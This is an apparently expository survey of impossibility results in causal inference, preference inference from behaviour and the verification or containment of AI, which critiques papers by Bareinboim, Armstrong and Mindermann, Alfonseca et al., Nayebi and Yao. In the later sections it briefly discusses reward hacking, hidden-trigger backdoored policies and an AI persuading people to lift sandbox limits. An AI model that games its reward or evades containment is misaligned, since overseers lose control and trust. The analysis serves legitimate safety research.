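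To prove this, Bareinboim and colleagues build a countermodel for each model. If some variable influences another, they let a single hidden factor choose the values of all the variables at once, with each combination of values as frequent as before. The observations stay the same, but changing one variable no longer affects the others. This construction turns the house with the sensor into the house where the coin controls both lamps.

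If no variable influences any other, the alternative model adds an influence that does not show in observational data. For instance, let X and Y be separate fair coin flips. In the alternative model, somebody flips two fair coins, and X is 1 if they match. Y is 1 if the first coin is heads, or if the first is tails, the second is heads and X is 1. The second case never occurs when X is left alone, because X is 0 when the coins differ. But if somebody sets X to 1, it can occur, and the chance that Y is 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. So variables can be statistically independent even though one affects the other.

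Ibeling and Icard, who had both worked on the original theorem, reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). They showed that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, which is a set that is negligible in another mathematical sense.

### Why more data or a larger network does not help

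More data would give better estimates of how often each combination of values occurs. In the example of the lamps, those frequencies are already known exactly. The problem is identifiability, since even unlimited observations fit more than one answer. (The same problem arises when one tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.)

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether powerful neural networks could avoid the theorem. They defined neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose rules are neural networks. They proved that every structural causal model has a neural counterpart that matches it at all three layers. The network can therefore always represent the right answer, so nothing like the XOR problem arises.

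But training on observations requires only that the network match the frequencies in the data. Many settings of its weights match them equally well but give different answers about interventions. Xia and colleagues therefore found that the causal hierarchy theorem still holds for neural networks, however large.

### What experiments and assumptions add

The theorem covers methods that use only information from a lower layer. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not rule out causal inference in general. In the lamp example, switching X on by hand a few times would show which house one is in.

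A randomized trial does the same for a drug. Patients are assigned the drug at random, so a hidden cause of recovery cannot also determine who gets it. Yang and Bareinboim explain in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that a newer kind of experiment can answer some counterfactual questions, such as how a diet would affect people who would naturally have chosen a different one. But no experiment can measure how many patients would recover with a drug but not without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both ways.

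When an experiment is impossible, researchers can add assumptions about what influences what, usually drawn as a diagram with arrows. In the drug example, they might assume that physicians base their prescriptions only on blood pressure and chance. They can then compare patients with similar blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, 100 per cent survive with the drug and 70 per cent without it. Among the rest, about 1.6 per cent survive with the drug and 31 per cent without it. About 24 per cent of all patients have high blood pressure. Weighting the two groups by size gives 25 per cent survival if everyone takes the drug and 40 per cent if nobody does, which are the correct answers.

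If physicians also noticed other signs of resistance, this calculation could be wrong, and the observations might not reveal the error. Even a correct diagram may not be enough if a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same diagram and the same observations, but the chance of the outcome after treatment is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly which causal questions a diagram makes answerable.

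Approaches other than Pearl's also need extra assumptions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare his approach with two other frameworks and describe such assumptions as a requirement of causal inference generally.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had used an argument of this form long before the theorem. In the decades after the Second World War, they built large forecasting models from relationships in past data, such as how household spending varied with income. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such models could not reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Ragnar Frisch had made the basic argument in 1938.

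For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But perhaps firms hired more workers only because they mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. If so, they would stop once they expected the inflation. Past data could look the same whether or not firms had hired because of this mistake.

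Many economists responded by building models from assumptions about people's goals and available technology, which they expected to stay the same under a new policy. This approach also adds causal assumptions, and the forecasts are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Do language models fall under the theorem?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, without running any experiments. Pearl wrote in *The Book of Why* that deep-learning systems would never answer questions about interventions as long as they used only observational data and had no causal model. He later told Amstat News (2023) that this restriction no longer held, because the data are now text, which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

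The lamp example shows why he changed his mind. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "I switched X on by hand and Y stayed off." A language model only observes this sentence, but the sentence describes an experiment whose result rules out the house with the sensor. The theorem is still true, but a model trained on such text is outside the method class, at least for questions about the lamps. *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that text also records people's decisions, along with what they knew and what happened.

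*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models absorb the patterns in how scientists describe interventions, and that these patterns follow real causes because the scientists understood those causes. On this view, the models get their causal assumptions from scientists and depend on those scientists being right.

Critics reply that a model can repeat causal facts without understanding them. Zečević et al., in *Causal Parrots*, conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions only when their training text contained the relevant facts. The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, draws on Pearl's views to argue that the models cannot learn causal relations at all. That conclusion is hard to derive from the theorem alone, because text can report interventions.

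*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) makes the more practical objection that language models learn correlations between words, so their causal judgements vary with word order, irrelevant details and the distance between two events in a passage. These would be serious weaknesses, but they are evidence about how reliably models extract causal information from text, not about whether the text contains it.

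*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a system can learn more from a record of other people's experiments than the facts it contains. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an expert working with five variables, A to E. The links between the variables were different in each round. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the best intervention for raising a given target. In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

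Lampinen and colleagues then tested the network on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. The network discovered the new link by running its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than correlation-based strategies did. As the theorem suggests, the network could not succeed without intervening during the test. The researchers also showed that a language model trained only to predict text could apply a strategy of experimenting after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

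In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) goes further and argues that training on text itself resembles experimentation. Language models are trained on the same words in a huge range of contexts, so they can learn which changes in wording affect what follows. This may well explain how they learn to predict text. The argument seems less convincing for causes in the world, because comparing cases works only if no hidden factor changes along with the one being studied. In both houses, X and Y are always on or off together, so the comparison would make X look like a cause of Y in each.

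*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a model with the right causal assumptions may answer causal questions incorrectly if it has the wrong observed frequencies. For example, someone who knew how physicians prescribed the drug but had the wrong rate of high blood pressure would still miscalculate the survival rates. The paper tests whether language models know such frequencies for real populations, and presents the results as evidence against treating the models as if they already had causal knowledge.

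So whether the theorem covers a language model depends on the question and on what information the model has about it. According to *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?* (2025), researchers who use language models to find causes have mostly given them the names and descriptions of the variables. A model that reads "smoking" and "lung cancer" can draw on a century of medical writing, including reports of experiments. If the columns are labelled X and Y and contain only observations, the theorem applies to the model.

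## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

One approach to AI alignment is to have an AI system infer people's goals from what they do and then pursue those goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives a one-line proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal the goals, even if the system knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Researchers have mostly responded by adding assumptions about how people turn goals into actions.

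### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Programmers supply a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation. Writing one is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but much harder for a task such as cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

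Copying the person's behaviour would be simpler than inferring the reward behind it, but a program that does so repeats the person's mistakes and may fail in unfamiliar situations. A program given the reward can search for better actions than the person found. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of reward inference. Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

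Inferring what people want from their actions requires an assumption about how they choose. The simplest is that they always take the best available action. Many methods allow for random mistakes by assuming Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after the action, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If one route is worth 1 more than the only alternative, a person with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 takes it 95 per cent of the time.

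Many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that assumed the student had a weakness for immediate pleasures instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. It might then delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

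### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together, R and p produce the policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The AI has to infer R from π.

Suppose Anna drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. One day somebody swaps the sugar and salt jars, and she puts salt in her coffee. Each of these pairs of planner and reward produces exactly that behaviour:

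| Planner | Reward for what Anna does | Reward for anything else | What an AI pursuing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Serve the same drinks, including the salty coffee |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Serve anything except those drinks |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list and ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | Have no reason to prefer any drink |

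Another explanation is that Anna likes sugar and didn't notice the swap. It fits her behaviour no better than the pairs in the table, although most people would prefer it.

A person's policy π, meaning how they act in each situation, is compatible with any reward function R. The person's planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, could ignore R and always output π. Every reward function would then lead to the same behaviour, so the policy alone cannot rule out any possibility for what the person wants.

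This is a barrier result that depends on no unproved assumption. It applies to every method that uses only the policy, and the alternative pairs are its countermodels. It leaves less room for a remedy than the causal hierarchy theorem, where an experiment could supply the missing information. Here, the AI already knows how Anna would act in every experiment, and those actions fit all the pairs, so further experiments would not help it choose between them.

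An AI can't solve the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if Anna might want either coffee or tea, an AI that tosses a coin to choose loses half of what is at stake on average, whichever she wants. An AI that favours one drink loses more than half on average if she wants the other.

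In an earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong used an even simpler agent to show why this matters for manipulation. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wants, freed it to press the button it wanted all along, or changed which button it enjoys. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, but an AI that can influence people needs to tell them apart.

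### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the simplest pair would be the right one. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short extra piece of program. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
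2. Another short piece of program turns the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For the indifferent pair, it uses the policy as the fixed list and sets every reward to zero. All three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Any pair has a reversed version, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner undoes the change. The two versions have nearly the same complexity, so simplicity cannot be relied on to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

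Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is more complex than the pairs in the table, and they support this with informal arguments. The right pair must describe human biases in great detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

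These arguments are fairly weak. Human behaviour is itself very complex, so the right pair could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Similarly, the laws of nature and the starting conditions imply what would have happened in other circumstances, which a record of events does not, yet they may be the shortest description of that record.

The argument about reversed rewards does not need the conjecture, but it shows only that the two explanations are close in complexity. Under a common rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times less likely than the other. The proof does not establish how large the difference is or which explanation is simpler. Preferring simpler explanations is therefore not guaranteed to find the right reward, though it could still do so in some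 cases.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the right pair is a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary languages meet this requirement, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as a reasonable language.

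Other measures of complexity do not obviously help. If the measure counts running time as well as program length, the indifferent pair still does well because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two pairs also do well if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, while limiting only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

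Machine-learning researchers usually favour simpler models through regularization, which penalizes complexity during training. In a note introducing a later version of Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah says the proof does not clearly extend to every penalty of this kind, but he thinks it suggests that such penalties would fail too.

### Assumptions that people supply

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and propose building them into AI systems. A method that includes these assumptions uses more than the policy, so the theorem does not cover it.

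Deciding which assumptions to include is difficult. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested starting with obvious facts, such as that somebody who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong replied that particular rewards are easy to exclude this way, but a vast number of others remain. He also thought nobody had stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail.

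Looking inside the person's brain might supply some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money, and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker than hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better than hers. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently, so an observer who could read her reasoning would know which she wanted. With a real brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

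*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that even a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward when actions can vary continuously.

A known bias can help an observer infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person could go past a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward they value more, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, revealing their preference.

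### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but an anti-rational planner with the reversed reward fits both that assumption and the behaviour equally well. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they trained the program on some tasks for which they gave it the person's reward. In the other, the program started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

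They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted ones, overconfident ones and some who gave in to nearby temptations. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The researchers measured how much true reward a planner could collect by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
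|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner from a nearly rational starting point | 86% |
| Learn the planner without that starting point | 3% |

The last method failed even though it was good at predicting behaviour. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the method predicted 72 per cent of their actions in new mazes, compared with 64 per cent for the method with a nearly rational starting point. It had found a planner and a reward that together explained the behaviour, but the reward was useless on its own, which the theorem allows.

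Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because the neural networks they used as planners were imprecise. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner scored 98 per cent, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87 per cent.

Schwarzer and colleagues left out the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which both were known. The network came close to the best possible score on the benchmark from Shah's study, and in simulated robot tasks it could learn from very poor demonstrations. But the method works only if people behave the same way when it is used as they did in the training examples.

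The theorem does not cover methods that use known rewards, so the barrier does not apply to either team's work. An experimenter can choose the rewards in a maze or tell laboratory volunteers what to aim for. It is much harder to see how anyone would get the correct answers to questions such as how much risk a patient really wants to take.

### What remains unclear when the planner is known

Even if researchers knew the planner, many rewards could still fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits the behaviour of a perfectly rational planner, since every action is then equally good.

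Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data can reveal in this case. The reward is partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it down to a set of candidates. For a Boltzmann-rational person, two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same:

- *Potential shaping.* Give the person 5 points for arriving at a shop and take 5 away when they leave, with a small adjustment if later rewards count for less. The visit is worth the same as before, so they have no reason to change their route.
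- *Redistribution among outcomes.* Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B have the same average as 0 for A and 10 for B, so the person acts the same way under both.

Economists had already found this problem in their models of how people make choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that behaviour does not identify the reward in these models.

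The ambiguity is often harmless if the AI acts in the same environment as the person, because the same actions are best under all the candidate rewards. It can become harmful when the environment changes. If the action in the example now always leads to A, it is worth 10 under one reward and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward can take essentially any value for actions whose outcomes have changed, at least when rewards may depend on outcomes. Observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

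These results take the planner as given, so they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The same is true of methods that pick one candidate reward function by convention. For example, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the reward for one "anchor action" is known in each situation, which determines the rewards for all the other actions.

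*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person has some chance of taking every action, a standard model of noisy rationality can always explain their choices with some reward, which need not be the person's own. This explanation is a noisy version of the rational pair in Anna's table, in which she wanted her coffee salty.

### Whether language models already have the assumptions

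Large language models could be another source of normative assumptions. Their training text is full of judgements about what people want: novels explain characters' motives, and people who have salted their coffee write that they thought it was sugar. A model trained on this text will probably choose the sensible explanation of Anna's behaviour, even though nobody has programmed a theory of human bias into it. Schwarzer and colleagues list several robotics projects that already obtain rewards from large pretrained models, usually by describing the task to the model in words.

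Strictly speaking, the theorem also applies to text, because writing is behaviour. Anna's policy includes everything she would say, and the indifferent planner would also produce the sentence "I thought it was sugar". Her words are evidence of what she wants only if we assume that people are usually sincere and know their own wishes reasonably well. Most people already accept this normative assumption, and it makes text far more informative than actions alone.

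Training on text is therefore a promising way to supply normative assumptions without writing them all down, but text also reflects people's disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements about behaviour varied between cultures and people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A model would learn several standards, and someone would have to choose which to use. Getting a model to report what it has learned is a separate problem, with its own counterexample.

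### Effect on later research

The theorem seems to have led researchers to modify inverse reinforcement learning rather than abandon it. Shah et al. and Schwarzer et al. both cite it as a reason to add information beyond behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions it alongside attempts to learn the planner from data, then studies how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

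Armstrong did not give up on the approach either, and wrote under his post that he wanted to "make it work". By 2022 he was working on what an AI should do when the concepts behind its goals break down, as he explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

Researchers still usually start by assuming that people are rational. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey describes both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics as assuming that people's choices maximize their expected reward. This assumption matters more for some uses than for others. For example, a model of the Danish car market discussed in the survey predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. Several pairs of planner and reward could support the same forecast of which cars people would buy, but the claim that people would be better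 off also requires their purchases to reflect what they want.

Some recent work weakens the assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the requirement that the person acts optimally and works with a set of feasible rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for aspects of a task that a person may have neglected, then asks the person to give another demonstration with attention to them. It treats the person as more rational about those aspects in the new demonstration than about the rest of the task. The method still assumes that the planner attends to what the robot has asked about, but it does not treat every demonstration as equally good evidence of what the person wants.

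## Undecidability and complexity arguments against verifying AI alignment

Even if researchers knew exactly what people wanted from an AI system, they would still have to check that the system would do it. Several writers argue that such checks are impossible or would take too long, and some conclude that nobody can make advanced AI safe. The best-known argument rests on a correct theorem about computer programs, but the theorem concerns a harder task than the one AI designers face.

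### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program does not always settle this, because a program that has run for a year may stop a minute later. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

The proof is by diagonalization. If some program H could solve the problem, one could write a program D that uses H to check whether a given program stops when run on its own text. D then stops exactly when H predicts that the given program won't. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

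A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers every case correctly. Many cases can still be easy. For example, whether a program will eventually stop is undecidable in general, but a program whose only instruction is "print hello" clearly will.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others do not. Rice's theorem states that all such properties are undecidable. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

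### A program that would detect harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a control program that blocks the AI whenever running it would harm people and allows it otherwise. The control program needs a procedure, Harm, that can tell the two cases apart. They prove that no such procedure works for every program:

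1. Suppose Harm always decides correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then carries out some action that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T stops on I. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

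Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) adapts the proof to language models. It supposes a checker that can tell whether any given model will ever produce a sentence advocating violence. One can build a model that simulates a program T, writes a harmless sentence about each step, and writes a sentence advocating violence if T stops. The checker would again solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The essay then goes too far by concluding that it is impossible to prevent language models from producing such sentences. A model that always replies "I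 can't help with that" never advocates violence, which is trivial to prove. The essay grants that most alignment researchers aim to reduce risk and do not expect perfect behaviour in every circumstance.

### Why one verified system is enough

The main reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but designers need a proof about only one program, and they can write that program to make the proof easier. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

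Alfonseca and colleagues' extra assumption is meant to block this reply. If the AI may run any program, checking the AI seems to require checking every program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that such an AI could still solve the problems people care about. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons.

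Even a system that runs arbitrary programs may be containable. Web browsers run code written by strangers, and their developers limit which files and devices that code can reach instead of trying to predict what it will do. Such limits sometimes fail because of bugs, and an AI might persuade a person to lift them, but neither kind of failure is related to the halting problem.

The theorem also requires Harm to classify both harmful and harmless programs correctly. A checker that approves a program only after finding a proof of its safety will never approve a harmful one, as long as the proof's assumptions about the world are true. It errs only by rejecting harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that, at best, people must accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but the theorem allows all of the errors to be rejections of harmless machines.

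They also doubt that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, can help. They say it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use an unrestricted programming language and take in the state of the world. The first point is weak, since programmers have verified software written in unrestricted languages. The second is more serious, because a proof about a program shows what the program will output, but predicting whether that output will hurt anyone requires a model of the world. Nobody has such a model for an AI that acts on whole economies, but Rice's theorem does not show that this gap in knowledge is permanent.

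A theorem would rule out verified AI only if it showed that no AI capable of useful work can be proved safe. Neither Rice's theorem nor Alfonseca and colleagues' argument shows this. CSER adds that this reply is no reason for complacency, because complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee in practice.

Melo and co-authors extend this reply by proposing to build AI systems from components with proven properties. This avoids undecidability in the same way as a programming language in which every loop repeats a number of times fixed before the loop begins. Every program in that language stops, so nobody needs to check. Safety is harder to prove than stopping. Someone first has to state it precisely enough to prove. Safe parts can also be dangerous together, as two medicines can be, so the proofs must cover the combinations. And the most capable AI systems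 today get their abilities from billions of learned numbers, for which nobody has comparable proofs.

### How much communication agreement needs

The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is limited. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But with only 300 bits, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The important practical question is therefore how much time or communication a task requires.

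In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) measures how much communication agents need to reach approximate agreement. His model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks, such as judging whether answers are honest or harmless. Each task has up to D possible states, which could be conversations an AI might have, and an objective that scores each state from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different information about which state they are in. They exchange messages until any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every task, with a probability of failure below δ.

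The model descends from a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. He showed that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's current estimates, cannot agree to disagree. Scott Aaronson later worked out how many messages they need. Nayebi drops the shared starting beliefs and writes ν for the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. He proves these bounds, up to constant factors:

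| What the bound covers | Communication |
|---|---|
| Every way of exchanging messages | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Exchanges that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than they began | At least MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Exchanges in which each bit has a limited effect and the agents first construct shared starting beliefs by a standard method | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's own procedure, for agents with unlimited computing power | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

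The lower bounds describe the worst case, meaning that for some objectives and starting beliefs, the agents need at least that much communication. According to Nayebi, they show that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the first bound is much milder than that suggests. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, ignoring the constant. This bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes exponential only if that number is exponentially large. The upper bound for Nayebi's procedure is much higher. In the same example with δ = 0.01, its second term alone is 10²¹ messages, so the amount of communication actually needed could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

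The number of states, D, is a greater obstacle. A task described by 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and no one could exchange that many bits. But D appears only in the lower bound for agents who build shared beliefs about the whole set of states. A procedure that uses some regularity among the states, or ignores most of them, may avoid that bound.

Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's views by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only slightly, for instance about a state with a probability of one in a million, his lower bound implies that they need on the order of a million samples before the first message. In the worst case, the number of samples is exponential in D. For two agents who share their starting beliefs and have one task, with ε and δ both set to 1/2, he estimates that the number of sampling and scoring steps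 has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one procedure, which must also imitate perfectly rational agents closely enough to fool an observer, so it does not rule out faster procedures.

Nayebi concludes from the sampling result that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". Reward hacking means that an AI scores well on the measure its trainers use without doing what they wanted. The theorem shows that sampling misses rare states, but it doesn't model an AI that is trying to score well. The conclusion therefore also requires the assumption that training pushes the AI toward the missed states. This is plausible, since a strong optimizer tends to find errors in its measure, but the theorem does not prove it.

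Nayebi calls his model a best case because its agents are honest and rational, so real alignment should be at least as hard. That follows only if alignment requires the kind of agreement he models. An AI that stops and asks whenever it is uncertain might be safe without matching anyone's expected scores, and Nayebi acknowledges that full agreement on them is not always necessary. Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment, because agents could agree on an estimate and all be wrong, or an AI could agree with people about a score and then act against it. The model also takes the objectives as given, so it leaves out the problem of finding out what people want.

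Nayebi's practical advice is sensible whatever one thinks of his larger claims. He recommends that developers choose a small set of values that most people accept instead of trying to specify every value, concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, and design exchanges between people and AI that use the structure of the task. He is cautiously optimistic, concluding that alignment is tractable in principle if people limit their objectives.

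### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that aligning AI through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour. Yao argues that to teach an AI a safety rule, they would need examples covering every situation, which they could produce only if they already had that list. But programs learn to recognize cats from incomplete examples. They still make mistakes, so a more defensible version of the argument would be that examples alone cannot guarantee perfect safety.

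Yao supports the claim with theorems from several fields. One of the sound ones, about verification, uses the class coNP, the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables is one of the hardest problems in coNP. Given such a formula, Yao constructs an AI policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input, so checking that the policy is always safe means checking that the formula is always true. A fast method for checking every policy would therefore prove that P = NP. This barrier is conditional on P ≠ NP, and like Rice's theorem it rules out only a general method, so there could still be a fast check for a policy designed to be easy to verify.

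Yao says the difficulty remains when people accept a small error rate, such as one in a billion. The proof does not support this. If the policy's input has m bits, a single unsafe input gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, and the proof works only for tolerances below that. For a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29, and an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly 537 million possible inputs. For longer inputs, the proof does not cover the tolerance that Yao considers necessary. Random testing is also possible, since if a policy failed on more than one input in a billion, 4.6 billion random tests would find a failure 99 per cent of the time.

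According to another theorem, safe neural networks have zero volume among all possible networks, so training would essentially never find one. In the proof, a network is safe if its safety margin, which changes continuously as one adjusts the network, is at least ε. But if a network's margin is above ε, any small enough adjustment keeps it above ε, so the network is surrounded by other safe networks that together have positive volume. Yao's own experiment also suggests a positive volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. The expected number would be zero if safe policies had zero volume.

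This mistake matters because other results in the paper assume the zero-volume claim. Another theorem is meant to extend the impossibility results from perfect safety to any small error rate. Allowing more errors makes the set of acceptable policies larger, but the proof treats it as smaller.

Two more theorems fail for simple reasons:

- *No universal technique.* Yao claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. Suppose one technique throws away whatever policy it receives and substitutes one that always takes a safe default action. It works on every policy, including the one Yao constructs. The result would be useless for most purposes, but the theorem does not require usefulness.
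- *Hidden triggers.* Yao uses a pseudorandom function, the tool behind the natural proofs barrier, to build a policy whose dangerous behaviour is supposed to be extremely hard to detect. The policy misbehaves on about half of all inputs. Ten random tests would expose it 99.9 per cent of the time.

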